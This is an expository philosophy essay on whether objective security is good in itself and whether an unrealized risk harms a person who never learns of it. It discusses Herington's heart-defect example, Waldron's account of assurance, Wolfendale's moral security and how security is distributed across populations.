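# Objective security as a good that unrealized risk destroys

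## Being unharmed and being secure

In moral philosophy, security is the condition of a person who can count on keeping the things that make her life go well, such as her health, income, home and friends. Almost everyone wants security, usually because people without it tend to lose those things. Some philosophers hold that security is also good in its own right, so a danger can leave a person worse off even if it never strikes and she never hears of it. Their opponents reply that a danger that never strikes and frightens nobody does not leave anyone worse off.

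### Ava, Bao and Carol

The philosopher Jonathan Herington illustrated the dispute with a story in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* (2019). He adapted it from Michael Selgelid's chapter on the value of security in *Ethics and Security Aspects of Infectious Disease Control* (2012).

Ava, Bao and Carol have led equivalent lives up to their thirtieth birthday, when each has an ultrasound scan of her heart. Ava's scan shows a congenital defect that gives her a 30 percent chance of sudden death each year. The clinic tells her this, and she understands at once how serious it is. Bao has the same defect, but the laboratory mixes up the results and tells her that she is healthy, and nobody ever discovers the mistake. Carol's heart is healthy, and the clinic tells her so.

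For the next ten years the three women live outwardly identical lives, with the same circumstances, choices, successes and failures. Then all three die in a car accident on their fortieth birthday. The defect never does anything to Ava or Bao, which takes a great deal of luck. Someone who runs a 30 percent risk of death every year has only about a 2.8 percent chance (0.7^10) of surviving ten years.

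Ava fared worse than Carol because she presumably spent a decade in fear. It is harder to say what, if anything, Bao lacked, since she felt and did the same things as Carol and died at the same time. Yet Herington grants that many people who had to choose between the two lives would take Carol's, even knowing that they would notice no difference from the inside.

Herington deliberately chose a disease rather than an attacker as his example. A man who plays with explosives in his basement plausibly wrongs his neighbours even if they never explode, because he fails to treat his neighbours as equals. Readers who disapprove of him may then mistake their disapproval for a judgment about how well the neighbours' lives are going. A faulty heart involves no disrespect, so the disease example avoids this confusion.

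### Objective, belief and felt security

The obvious answer is that Carol had security and Bao did not, though Bao was entirely confident of her health and calm about it. In ordinary speech that confidence and calm count for something, and the Latin *securitas* literally meant freedom from care. Writers on the subject have long distinguished objective from subjective security for this reason. Herington thinks the subjective kind conflates two different things, so he distinguishes three senses of the word.

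Objective security is the condition of being free of threats to a good, whatever anyone believes or feels. Herington calls this "fact-relative security" and defines it by the chance that the person will enjoy the good. Belief security is a person's own confidence that she will keep the good. Felt security is calm, or the absence of fear. In *Being Sure and Living Well*, the political theorist J. A. M. Daemen (2022) keeps this division but prefers the term "absence of fear" for felt security. She points out that a lost toddler feels relief on getting her parents back, whereas feeling secure is more of a background feeling that people hardly notice.

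Carol was secure in all three senses, and Bao in all but the objective one. Given any two of these senses, a person can be secure in either one without being secure in the other.

People can be wrong about whether they are secure. Most of the passengers on the Titanic were sure that the ship could not sink. Herington gives the reverse case of a fourth woman, Dina, who has a sound heart and plenty of evidence for it but believes that she has Ava's defect. People's feelings can also differ from their beliefs about their security. A person with an anxiety disorder may be convinced that she will keep her job and her health and still feel anxious, while an undocumented migrant on anti-anxiety medication may feel calm even though she knows her prospects are poor. Felt security can differ from objective security as well. Daemen describes a worker who worries about losing her job, unaware that she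 is about to get a contract extension. In her opposite example, people now alive have little objective security of an unaltered climate, but the threat of climate change upsets them only from time to time.

The chapter *The Meaning of 'Security'*, part of a book on world politics, argues that the objective sense has a better claim to the word than the others. Feeling secure amounts to believing, rightly or wrongly, that one is secure, whereas *being* secure can't be restated as a fact about someone's psychology. Daemen disagrees. She doubts that most people would credit the fretting worker with full job security, and she reserves the full ideal, which she calls "security as sureness", for someone who has all three. Neither position is a verdict on Bao. The objective sense may well come first in the order of definition, since the beliefs are beliefs about it, but it doesn't follow that objective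 security itself does anyone any good.

### Security for whom, in what, against what

Carol was healthy but died in a car. If being secure meant being safe from everything, she was not secure either, because she ran the same risks on the road as the other two. The claim that Carol was secure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what she was secure from.

David Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, wrote about the security of states, but he thought that most of his analysis would carry over to individuals and families. He started from Arnold Wolfers's 1952 characterization of security as "the absence of threats to acquired values", and changed it to a low probability of damage to acquired values. He made the change to cover threats such as earthquakes. A building code doesn't make an earthquake less likely, but it makes the people inside the buildings more secure because it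 makes damage less likely.

On Baldwin's account, anyone who talks about security has to say at least whose it is and which values it covers. Anyone comparing policies for achieving it also has to say how much security, from what threats, by what means, at what cost and in what period. Baldwin did not require all seven specifications every time, and four or five are enough here. From the age of thirty to forty, Carol's life was highly secure against death from heart failure, while Bao's was not. Neither was more secure than the other against death on the road.

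The phrase "a high degree" needs defending, because some people treat security as all or nothing. Baldwin cites an American general, Jacob Devers, who insisted that to be half secure is not to be secure at all. Baldwin replies that security, like most goals, cannot be attained completely, and that people speak of more and less security all the time. This seems right, and it matters to the argument because if only perfect safety counted, nobody would ever have had security to lose.

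The questions about means and cost don't apply to Bao, since nobody in the story was trying to protect her. They concern security as a practice, such as the use of guards, scans and armies, while Bao's case concerns only security as a state of being. Herington drew this distinction in an earlier chapter, *The Concept of Security* (2012), and complained that philosophers had paid too little attention to security as a state of being.

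The period matters much more, because security concerns the future. Daemen gives the example of someone who has signed a contract for a job that starts next month. She has security of the job before she has the job. Here Daemen goes beyond Wolfers and Baldwin, who speak only of values already acquired. The period can be a moment or a stretch of time. Herington mentions both the chance of having enough clean water tomorrow and the chance of having it every day for twenty years. In either case, a person has the security at one time and enjoys the good at another. At thirty-five, Bao did not have a good prospect of reaching thirty-six, though she survived. Because of that gap in time, a person can lack security in a good without ever lacking the good itself.

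### Judging before and after

Philosophers call a judgment *ex ante* if it is made before the outcome of a risk is known, and *ex post* if it is made afterwards. Suppose that a friend of Bao's sees the true scans on the thirtieth birthday. She will wish that Bao could change places with Carol, and she will be right, because Bao can expect far fewer years. Now suppose that the same friend looks back after the accident, knowing everything that happened. Bao got as many years as Carol, and the same things filled them. Herington asks the *ex post* question of whether Bao's life was nonetheless worse than Carol's.

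Something can be good for a person instrumentally or basically. It is instrumentally good if it helps to bring about other goods. Herington calls it basically good if it is part of her well-being or necessary for enjoying some part of it. On some theories, achievement is part of well-being, and achieving something takes more than getting it. A woman who plans, builds and runs a business that earns a million dollars has achieved something, but she would not have if she had inherited the money. Planning is thus necessary for achievement, so the ability to plan can be a basic good even if it is not itself part of well-being. Defenders of security can argue in the same way that freedom from risk is a basic good. They only need to find some part of well-being that nobody can have without it, and need not claim that freedom from risk is itself a part, as pleasure might be.

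No one in this debate denies that objective security is instrumentally good or that it is worth choosing *ex ante*, which makes it hard to tell whether it has any further value. People fit smoke alarms, buy insurance and pay extra for safer cars, but these choices don't prove that they value security for itself. A wish not to burn to death is enough to explain the smoke alarm. To test whether security has value beyond its usefulness, we need a life in which it would have made no difference to anything else, such as Bao's. She didn't know about the risk, so she felt no fear and took no burdensome precautions, and by luck the harm never came. If Carol's life was still better than Bao's, only the difference in objective security can explain why.

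The same caution applies to the most famous tribute to security in philosophy, an 1871 passage by John Stuart Mill that Daemen quotes. Mill called security "the most vital of all interests". In his view, nothing else protects us from evils, and without it no good would have any value to us beyond the present moment. If whoever was momentarily stronger could take anything from us in the next instant, only the gratification of the instant would be worth anything to us.

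Much of this is compatible with the view that security is merely useful. Where the strong can take what they like, people do lose their goods, and those who expect to lose them have little reason to build or save. But Mill wrote of what others *could* take, and read literally, he was making the stronger claim that a good which may vanish at any moment has already lost most of its worth, even if it never vanishes. Bao's case tests this reading, although Mill had stronger people in mind rather than weak hearts. Her friendships and her work lasted ten years, though her heart could have failed on any day. The claim that they were worth less to her than Carol's were to Carol is bold, and the passage contains no argument for it.

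Mill's reason also does not show that security outranks everything else. Baldwin considered a similar argument, that security must come first because people need it to enjoy any other value. He observed that the same could be said of breathable air, drinkable water or food. How much a person values a little more of any of them depends on how much she already has.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case for saying that an unrealized risk can harm the person who runs it comes to this:

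1. Security is more than the non-occurrence of harm.
2. It is good in itself, or as a necessary part of what is good.
3. A risk removes it for as long as the risk lasts, whether or not the harm occurs and whether or not anyone knows of the risk.
4. To take such a good away from a person is to harm her.

Someone can accept only the first three steps and hold that Bao's life lacked something good but that the risk did not harm her. Bao's story gives little help with step 4, because her defect is congenital and so nothing took her security away at thirty. Step 4 needs cases in which an event or another person deprives someone of security she had. It also has the most direct consequences for the law. A claimant in tort, the branch of law that deals with compensation for injuries, normally has to show a loss or harm. The philosopher Thomas Rowe notes in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021)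 that many more actions would call for compensation if risks of harm were themselves harms.

The critics do not all object at the same place.

- Herington denies step 2 for objective security, while accepting it for belief security and felt security.
- Daemen also denies step 2 for objective security, though she thinks that it adds to the value of the other two.
- Joseph Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, denies step 4, and his view that people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm tells against step 2 as well.
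- Rowe denies step 4, and he also puts pressure on step 3 by imagining someone who can predict perfectly that a given risk will come to nothing.
- A strict determinist threatens step 1: if the present state of the world already fixes the future, the chance that Bao's heart would kill her before forty was zero all along, and being secure is no different from turning out unharmed.

Herington mentions the determinist's worry in a footnote but sets it aside because he thinks there is good reason to treat the future as open.

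Yan Kai Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, says the dominant view is that exposure to risk is not a harm, and defends the minority view that it is. H. Orri Stefánsson (2024) also defends the minority view in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, a reply to Rowe. The paper begins with the case of a woman who has a dangerous heart condition all her life but never suffers from it or learns that she has it.

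## Waldron's account: from physical safety to assurance

Bao's heart never failed, so if security meant only not being harmed, she was as secure as Carol. In *Safety and Security*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) tried to work out what more it could mean. He had terrorism in mind rather than disease. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people said that they had to trade some liberty for more security, but philosophers could tell them far more about liberty than about security. When Waldron searched the titles of articles in two prominent journals of political philosophy, he found seventy with "liberty" or "freedom" and none with "security".

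Waldron gave the essay as a lecture at the University of Nebraska in January 2006, then published it at length in the Nebraska Law Review and in a shorter version in 2012. He asks what it is for individuals and populations to be secure, leaving aside national security, which concerns the power and integrity of the state. Much of the essay concerns rights and how security is distributed across a population, but he builds this on an account of what security is for one person.

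### Hobbes and the pure safety conception

Waldron starts with Thomas Hobbes, for whom the whole point of setting up a government is security. Hobbes rarely explained what he meant by it. He came closest in *The Elements of Law*, where he wrote that a man may consider himself secure when he can foresee no violence against him that the sovereign's power could not deter. The man may still have enemies who want to hurt him, as long as they fear the sovereign enough to leave him alone.

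This definition covers only violence by other people, so it doesn't apply to a weak heart. It also combines a fact about the man's outlook (what he can foresee) with a fact about the world (what the sovereign can deter). Hobbes clearly thought the sovereign's power had to be real, because in the same chapter he denies that a written covenant gives anyone reasonable security unless someone has the power to enforce it. Without that protection, he says, a man has no reason to give up his own advantages and make himself "a prey to others". He needs it before he lays down his weapons, and discovering afterwards that nobody had attacked would be no use to him. Waldron returns to a similar idea later in his essay, under the name of assurance.

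Hobbes usually wrote of security *of* something, such as life and limb, so Waldron wonders whether Hobbes's real concern was safety. That suggests the simplest account of security, which Waldron calls the pure safety conception. On this account, a person is secure to the extent that she is alive and unharmed and in no danger of death or injury. Her security against terrorism, for example, rises as the probability that terrorists will kill or injure her falls.

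The pure safety conception already makes Bao less secure than Carol, although both survived the decade. It is therefore enough to defend step 1 of the argument, that security is more than the non-occurrence of harm. Waldron's additions bear more on step 2, the claim that security is good in itself or as a necessary part of what is good. They are reasons for caring about security, and one of them might apply even to a person whom the danger never touched.

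Waldron argues that many of people's reasons for caring about a low risk of death are also reasons for caring about other things, and that a good account of security has to include whatever else those reasons support. He does not think that we can simply decide to use the word "security" in a richer sense.

### A mode of life, and freedom from fear

People under threat of attack worry about death and injury, but also about what Waldron calls their mode of life, meaning their daily routines and their reasonable hopes for how their lives will go. Their possessions matter too, because the routines and hopes depend on them. He imagines people who are safe from attack only because they spend much of their time cowering in sealed rooms, and others who can go about their routines in safety but have had to give up the ordinary ambitions of pursuing a career or raising a family. Neither situation,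 he says, would or should count as security. On his account, security protects what people have built up in a normal attempt to live by an ordinary plan, but it does not guarantee anyone a successful life.

Baldwin's question of which values a person is secure in helps answer the objection that the people in the sealed rooms do have security but sacrifice a great deal for it. They have security of life, but they can hardly be secure in routines they have already lost. On this reading, Waldron's addition lengthens the list of goods that a person can be secure in, without changing what it is to be secure in any one of them. It also gives no new reason to think that Bao was worse off than Carol, because Bao kept her routines and her hopes for all ten years.

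Waldron next adds freedom from fear to the concept of security. He regards fear as part of insecurity itself, so a frightened person is to that extent insecure even if she is in no danger. Fear does not always rise and fall in step with the probability of harm. If the danger of an attack drops but people stay as frightened as before, relieving their fear makes them more secure, in addition to the security they gained from the lower danger.

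Waldron admits that this leads to hard questions. Suppose that many Americans in 2006 feared terrorism as much as would have been reasonable in Israel at the time. If their government considered only the American level of danger, it would seem to condescend to people whose fear was real and debilitating. If it took Israeli measures to calm them, it would be responding to a level of danger that did not exist in America. And what should it do if nothing would calm them except locking up every young Muslim man in their cities? Tying security to objective facts about safety would avoid such questions, but Waldron refuses to do so because "we should not define our concepts just to avoid difficult questions".

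Waldron's account is therefore not purely objective. It implies that Herington's Dina, who has a sound heart but believes she has Ava's defect, is insecure if the belief frightens her. Ava lacked security in two ways, since she was in danger and presumably afraid. But Bao was never afraid, so if she lacked any part of security besides a low probability of death, it must be the part Waldron adds last.

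### Assurance

That addition is assurance. Waldron holds that people are not really secure if they merely turn out to be safe. They need a guarantee of their safety in advance, because they want to make plans and take up activities that last for years, and nobody can sensibly do that without expecting to be around to carry the plans out. A woman who finds out each evening that she has survived another day may be thankful, but she learns it too late to have planned on it. Waldron concludes that safety is a platform for other goods as well as an end in itself, and that it can serve as a platform only if people can rely on it beforehand. We cannot use our safety, he writes, if survival is just "the fortuitous outcome of a long process of shivering terror".

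This is a good argument against the view that only the outcome matters. It is less clearly an argument against the pure safety conception, which was about probabilities. Someone who survives by a fluke was very likely to die, so she was not secure on that conception either. To add anything, assurance has to involve more than a low probability of harm, perhaps people's awareness that the probability is low or some arrangement that keeps it low.

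Waldron takes the connection between security and assurance from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham called security the principal object of the law. Human beings, unlike animals, feel pleasure and pain in anticipation, so he thought the law must protect a man from losing what he has today and also guarantee him, as far as possible, against future losses. Bentham called this anticipation of the future *expectation*. It enables people to form a general plan of conduct, connects the moments of their lives into a whole, and extends to the generations that come after them.

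He applied this mainly to property. People will do work that brings them nothing until later only if they expect to keep the results, and he thought that they could expect this only where the law restrains those who would take the results away. Bentham listed four evils that follow from attacks on property:

- the lack of the thing itself,
- the pain of losing it,
- the fear of losing more, and
- the destruction of industry, as people who despair of enjoying the fruits of their work live from day to day.

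The lack and pain of a loss affect only the person who suffers it, but fear and idleness can spread through a whole country. Past a certain point, the fear of loss stops people from enjoying even what they still have. They hide it and enjoy it only in secret.

Waldron concedes that Bentham's emphasis on property does not quite suit his purpose. He takes from Bentham the idea that the law must do more than fend off each attack as it comes if it is to make people secure. People must also be able to count on that protection, and base their plans on it, before they know how any particular attack will turn out.

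Bentham says that the loss of a good is still a loss even if it remains unknown for ever, which comes close to describing Bao's case. Suppose that a slanderer talks a man's friend out of doing him a favour that he was not expecting. The slanderer has injured the man, who may never find out. But the man never receives the favour, whereas Bao's heart went on beating. The example shows that a person can lose something without knowing it, but leaves open whether running a risk is a way of losing something.

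The other three evils on Bentham's list do not help Bao's case either, because pain, fear and despair all depend on what the victim knows or believes. Bentham's general principle of security does not help either. It requires that events, so far as they depend on the laws, match the expectations that the laws have created. Bao's decade would satisfy the same principle applied to hearts, because she expected her heart to keep working and it did.

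### Can a way of enjoying goods be a good?

Waldron then suggests that security may be better understood as a mode in which people enjoy other goods. A person may enjoy her health securely, or her property, or the privacy of her home. This fits Hobbes's way of speaking, but it seems to conflict with step 2, because it is hard to see how something that is only a manner of having other things could also be good in itself. Waldron nevertheless writes that, if his suggestion is right, security is "not only a good in itself" but also something that underwrites other values.

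A sceptic can point out that nobody enjoys security on its own, and that security in something worthless has no value. A man who hates his job gains nothing from being certain to keep it, unless he needs the money. All the value seems to come from the good that the person is secure in.

But something can depend on another good for its existence and still add to the value of that good. Eating at leisure requires a meal, and a meal eaten at leisure is better than the same meal bolted in five minutes. In this sense a mode can be a distinct good, since two people can have the same thing and one can be better off because of how she has it. The mode then acts more like a multiplier than like another item on the list of goods. It raises the value of a good thing but adds nothing to a worthless one, so security in a hateful job need not count for anything.

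This shows that a mode *can* be a good, but not that security is one for somebody like Bao. Leisure improves a meal by changing what the eater feels. Fear presumably spoiled Ava's good years much as hurry spoils a meal, but no such feeling spoiled Bao's. If insecurity made Bao's years worse, it must have done so without changing how they felt.

Some modes may work like that. A singer who mistakes flattery for sincere praise feels just as pleased as if it were sincere, yet many people think she has received something worse. Defenders of objective security need to show that being secure is likewise better than falsely believing that one is secure. Neither calling security a mode nor Waldron's talk of underwriting shows this. An insurer that never has to pay a claim has still been useful to customers who dared to start a business because they had cover. But this value is instrumental, and the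 customers would have been just as daring if the policy had been worthless and they had not known it.

### Confidence and backing

The worthless policy shows that "assurance" is ambiguous. Having an assurance of safety can mean being confident of it, or it can mean that something actually backs it, as a solvent insurer backs a policy. Waldron uses the word in both ways. He introduces assurance as the other side of the connection between fear and insecurity, and he writes of "confidence or assurance" about the goods that security protects. These passages suggest a state of mind. But he also calls assurance a guarantee, and he says that the existence and effectiveness of fire brigades, hospitals, police forces and courts are crucial to it in normal times.

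Waldron illustrates worldly security with a passage from the Book of Judges, in which spies from the tribe of Dan find the people of Laish living in security, "quiet and unsuspecting". Twenty verses later, the Danites kill the people of Laish and burn their city. The story shows that people can be confident of their safety when nothing guarantees it.

The danger struck at Laish, and everyone can agree that the lack of protection was bad for the inhabitants. Unrealized risks are harder to judge. Suppose a fault disables all of a town's fire engines, nobody knows about it, and by luck no fire breaks out before a routine service fixes it. The townspeople open shops, take out mortgages and sleep well, as they would have with working engines. The fault left their confidence intact and destroyed only its backing. Bao's defect is similar, except that she never had the backing.

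On Waldron's argument from planning, a person needs confidence to make a plan and must survive to carry it out. Mistaken confidence is enough for making a plan, so Bao could plan at thirty just as well as Carol could, and Bao survived as long as Carol did. Backing makes survival more likely, and no one in this debate denies that instrumental value. But if someone was confident and survived, the argument gives no further reason to think that she also needed backing. Waldron's own image of survival without assurance, with its shivering terror, fits Ava but not Bao.

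A defender might answer that people can't really build on something that isn't there. Perhaps a plan that rests on a false medical report is defective even if it succeeds, just as a house on rotten foundations is defective even if the owners pull it down for some other reason before it collapses. This reply is promising, but Waldron does not argue for it. The philosopher Stephen John has worked out an argument from planning in more detail.

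Waldron's text does support a claim about the concept of security. If fire brigades and courts have to be effective for people to have assurance, then a person whose safety has no backing is not fully secure, however confident she is. Bao could thus lack security without knowing it, as step 3 requires, but it does not follow that she missed anything worth having.

Jessica Wolfendale's *Moral Security* (2017) divides theories of security into pure safety, freedom from fear and assurance accounts, and places Waldron's among the assurance accounts. She argues that, on the most plausible reading of his view, governments should put a reasonable degree of objective security first and may try to calm people's fears only if doing so does not interfere with that security.

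Wolfendale's reasons are largely about how unreliable fear is. Politicians and the media can stir it up for their own purposes, and precautions can create more of it. A householder who sees bars on the windows next door may fit bars of his own, even if burglary has not become more common. Her real-world example is American legislation against letting children play unattended or walk to school alone, which reinforces the belief that strangers are likely to abduct them, although children are statistically much safer than they used to be.

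These are good reasons for a government to spend its money on real dangers, but they do not show that objective security benefits a person to whom nothing would have happened anyway. Wolfendale does not dismiss the subjective side either. She writes that, in an important sense, to feel insecure is to be insecure.

### Physical safety and moral security

Waldron adds to the pure safety conception without replacing it. He insists that security must stay anchored in the physical safety of individual men and women, and he calls this anchoring "non-negotiable". Terrorists kill people as well as disrupting their lives, and it is not unreasonable for people to think first of survival. He also observes that people fight to stay alive long after it is clear that they have no enjoyment or freedom to look forward to, so they evidently do not value their safety merely as a means to carry out their plans.

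Wolfendale accepts that any plausible account of security must include physical safety, but she argues that all three kinds of theory leave out people's vulnerability to being treated as if they did not matter morally. Pure safety accounts cover people's vulnerability to bodily injury by others. Freedom from fear accounts also cover the damage that fear does to well-being, and assurance accounts also cover people's need for some stability over time.

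Wolfendale calls protection against this *moral security*. A person has objective moral security if her community and its institutions in fact treat her interests and welfare as morally important, and subjective moral security if she believes that they do. For Wolfendale, such treatment means that others recognize a person's basic needs and her standing to demand her rights, and believe what she says about her own experience. It does not include social esteem, so people can think a man dull and untalented without denying him moral security.

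Courts can damage moral security by passing lenient sentences. Brock Turner, convicted of sexual assault in California, received a six-month sentence and served three months, although prosecutors had asked for six years. Wolfendale argues that such leniency affects women whom nobody has attacked, because they learn from it how little a crime against them would count. It also does less to deter future attackers.

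Waldron questioned whether a right to moral security, as Wolfendale proposes it, requires anything more than treating people as morality requires. Wolfendale replies that a person has an interest in not being attacked and a separate interest in being recognized as someone whom others ought not to attack. The distinction seems sound, but it takes her some way from physical safety, on which Waldron bases his account. She suggests that a state might lose some of its legitimacy by seriously undermining its citizens' moral security, even if they were all physically safe.

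Objective moral security, like Bao's health, can be missing without anyone noticing. Wolfendale allows that a woman may be unaware that her society gives her interests less weight than other people's. Suppose such a woman is never the victim of a crime, and so never learns that the police would have dismissed her complaint. Many people will feel that her life lacked something, and they may be tempted to conclude the same about Bao's life.

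But Herington kept disrespect out of his example by choosing a disease. The woman's society already disregards her, whether or not anyone ever attacks her. Her case may show that disrespect can be bad for someone who never discovers it, but it doesn't show the same about risk alone, which is all Bao faced.

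## Security as a public good and a basic right

Bao and Carol each ran her own risks, and nobody made Carol safer by making Bao less safe. But a government has to protect millions of people at once, and a measure that makes some safer can endanger others. Waldron therefore separates the *depth* of security, what it amounts to for one person, from its *breadth*, what it amounts to for a whole population. Breadth would raise few problems if security were, as some economists have thought, a good that everyone in a country automatically shared, because a state that provided it for anyone would then provide it for all.

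### Defence as a public good

Economists call a good public if no one can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A shield against ballistic missiles is a standard example. It protects everyone in the city beneath it, including those who refused to pay, and a newcomer does not weaken anyone else's protection. Private firms struggle to sell such a good because people can enjoy it without paying, so the state usually taxes everyone and provides it.

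In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson classed defence, the police and the courts as public goods. He thought that they benefit practically everyone in the nation, and that a state could not feasibly deny their protection to people who did not pay their share.

Waldron calls this "a bit of a cheat". He says the benefit everyone shares is that of belonging to a nation that its enemies do not attack. That benefit is public more or less by definition, because whether an enemy has attacked a country has the same answer for all its citizens, even though some may be much safer than others.

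Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an enemy will attack a country this year. If it does, a dockworker who lives beside the naval port has a 20 percent chance of being killed, and a farmer in the hills has a 0.1 percent chance. Both face the same chance of an attack, but the dockworker's overall risk of being killed in one this year is 200 in 100,000, while the farmer's is 1 in 100,000.

A country with weak defences and aggressive neighbours is not secure even if nobody attacks it, just as Bao was not secure even though her heart kept beating.

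Waldron grants that some protection does work like a public good. When the police break up a terrorist cell that was planning to bomb large targets, they remove a threat to a great many people at once, and no one's relief comes out of anyone else's. But he gives three reasons why states do not provide security as a whole so evenly:

- People are differently placed. Some regions are more vulnerable than others, and some people cannot avoid exposure, such as poor people in Israel who have no choice but to travel by bus.
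- The authorities may act against some threats and ignore others, or act for the sake of some people and not others. When money and guards are scarce, communities compete for them.
- Some protective measures are themselves dangerous. If the police shoot suspected terrorists on sight, people who happen to fit the description may be in more danger of a violent death than everyone else, once we count the police as well as the terrorists.

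Waldron's introduction to *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010) gives a real case of the last kind. On 22 July 2005, two weeks after the London bombings, police officers at Stockwell underground station mistook Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician, for a suspect and shot him dead. The policy meant to protect people in London had made him much less safe.

The legal scholar Barry Friedman, in *What Is Public Safety?* (2022), goes further and denies that protection from violence is a public good at all. He says clean air is a much better example. He argues that protection fails the first test because people can hire guards or move into gated communities, and because the state can protect some neighbourhoods and neglect others. It fails the second because the supply is limited. People can wait two hours for the police, and in June 2020 more than 2,000 emergency calls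 to the police in Cleveland, Ohio, went unanswered. Friedman also thinks Olson was wrong about payment, since some American jurisdictions charge people a fee for their own arrest.

Friedman's examples show that people can buy the *services* of guards and police officers, and that the supply can run out. They do not undermine Waldron's case of the terrorist cell, where the benefit reaches people who never called anyone. Protection seems to be public in some of its effects and private in others, which is close to Waldron's view.

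### Comparing two populations

If people in the same country can differ in how secure they are, we need a way to judge how secure they are as a group. Adding up their risks, the obvious method, leaves out much of what we want to know.

Imagine a town of a thousand people, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violent death each year, so the town can expect one such death a year. The mayor can choose between two policies. Policy A halves everyone's risk. Policy B cuts the risk to 0.2 in 1,000 for 900 people but raises it to 3 in 1,000 for the other 100, perhaps because they resemble people the police are looking for.

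| | Now | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| People safer than now | – | 1,000 | 900 |
| Lowest individual risk | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 in 1,000 | 0.2 in 1,000 |
| Highest individual risk | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

The expected deaths under Policy B are 0.18 among the 900 (900 × 0.0002) and 0.3 among the 100 (100 × 0.003). The town is slightly more secure under B than under A if we measure security by total expected deaths. It is also more secure if we count how many people are safer, since nine in ten are. But each of the 100 runs six times the risk she would run under A, and three times the risk she runs now. Over ten years, her chance of a violent death is about 3 percent under B and about 0.5 percent under A.

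Two towns can have the same total of expected deaths but distribute the risk very differently. A town of 1,000 people has 0.48 expected deaths a year if each person's risk of death is 0.48 in 1,000, and also if one person has a 48 percent chance of death and the other 999 are in no danger. Someone who knows only the total therefore cannot tell who is secure.

The total still matters. In a country of 50 million people with the same proportions, Policy A would leave 25,000 violent deaths a year and Policy B 24,000. Saving a thousand lives a year is a strong reason to choose B. But that reason concerns the number of deaths, and someone could accept it while admitting that B leaves five million people much less secure.

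Waldron finds something like the head count in Hobbes, who wrote that a sovereign has done his duty if he has tried to provide for the welfare of as many subjects as possible. Hobbes reasoned that a sovereign can act only through general laws, which are bound to leave some people out. Waldron replies that Hobbes never showed why a sovereign could not also step in case by case. As alternatives, Waldron mentions treating security as a right, which guarantees everyone at least a minimum, or as one of the goods that a theory of justice has to distribute fairly.

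Friedman reports that Waldron, in the longer version of his essay, rejects the idea that a government may make some people safer at the expense of others. He holds that a legitimate government must either bring everyone up to a certain level of safety or make everyone substantially safer, whatever their starting level. Policy B fails the second requirement because it makes 100 people worse off, but it might meet the first if the required level were low enough.

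Friedman finds this rather sparse, and hopes that Waldron means the first requirement. A government could meet the second by halving every risk. Someone whose risk fell from 10 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 would then still face ten times the risk of a neighbour whose risk fell from 1 in 1,000 to 0.5 in 1,000. Friedman concludes that Waldron's theory is mainly about what governments may not do, which he thinks is fair enough for someone writing after 2001, when counterterrorism measures were falling heavily on Muslims in the United States.

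### Who gives up what

The same question about distribution arises when people speak of trading liberty for security. Waldron contrasts trade-offs within one person's life with trade-offs between people. A driver who has to wear a seat belt gives up a little freedom for more safety. Airport searches are similar because every passenger is both searched and made safer. But when an airline removes some Muslim men from a flight because a nervous passenger saw them praying and complained, the men lose liberty while any security gained goes to her.

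Waldron thinks that talk of "balancing" hides this difference. People start with trivial cases, such as taking off one's shoes at the airport, and then use the same reasoning to defend mass detention and abusive interrogation. He cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that people go to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, and asked why society should not likewise impose burdens on some people for the greater benefit of others. Nozick answered that there are only individual people, each with only one life, and that society is not a further person who gets the benefit.

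A defender of Policy B can reply that it need not set one group's interests against another's. Suppose the mayor will choose the 100 by lot. Before the draw, the trade-off is within each person's life, between a nine in ten chance of a risk of 0.2 in 1,000 and a one in ten chance of a risk of 3 in 1,000. Each person's overall risk is 0.48 in 1,000, slightly less than under Policy A, so everyone has a selfish reason to prefer B.

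This is a good reply when the lottery is real. Once the mayor has drawn the names, however, the 100 are less secure than their neighbours, even if the mayor keeps the list secret and they live as confidently as Bao did. Actual policies rarely involve a lottery. People usually know in advance whose faith or appearance will attract police attention.

Waldron recommends asking whose liberty and whose security a measure would change, and by how much, instead of how much liberty "we" should give up. He says governments owe a justification to the people who lose liberty or security under such measures, though he does not say that the measures are always wrong.

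### Is security a communal good?

So far security has looked like something that each person has more or less of, even if the state provides it for many people at once. Clean air is similar, since it is public in the economist's sense but each person benefits from it separately. Waldron calls a good *communal*, by contrast, if one person can enjoy it only because others enjoy it with her. A tolerant society is an example, since nobody can enjoy that good by herself.

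Ian Loader and Neil Walker argued in *Policing as a Public Good* (2001) that security is "unequivocally" a public good in this communal sense. In their view, people's safety depends on how they get on with one another and how strong the bonds between them are. They conceded that very aggressive policing might make some people safer, but held that it would degrade security as a public good by distributing civil liberties more unequally.

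In later work quoted by the criminologist Adam Crawford in *Thinking about Sustainable Security* (2014), they added that a person tends to be more secure when someone also looks after the security of those around her. They suspected that "private security" might be a contradiction in terms.

Crawford's account of private security partly supports them. Residents who pay to live in a gated community do not necessarily feel safer, because the gates remind them of what is outside. They may also resent paying twice and withdraw their support from public policing, which leaves a worse service for everyone else. Yet Crawford also says that security can become a "club good" that members share and outsiders lack, which would be impossible if no one could have security unless everyone did.

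Waldron partly agrees with Loader and Walker. After a terrorist attack, people often give one another assurance by making a point of carrying on together in public. Ordinary routines also depend on other people, as a teacher needs pupils and a shopkeeper needs customers. Someone who sees the state sacrifice another person's safety for hers has reason to wonder whether it will one day sacrifice hers for someone else's.

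Waldron raises an objection to this last point himself. A white American who does not look like an Arab or a Muslim may be right to think that the state will never treat him that way. Waldron replies that this man has still lost something, since he must now attribute his security to being white rather than to being American. That may well be a loss in how he understands his place in his country, but he is in no more danger than before.

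A communal good must be one that nobody could enjoy alone, and Carol's case shows more directly why security in general is not such a good. She was secure against heart failure because she had a healthy heart, and she would have been just as secure if everyone around her had had Bao's defect. Loader and Walker are probably right that people are usually safer when their neighbours are safe too, but that is a claim about what causes security, and it doesn't show that nobody could be secure alone.

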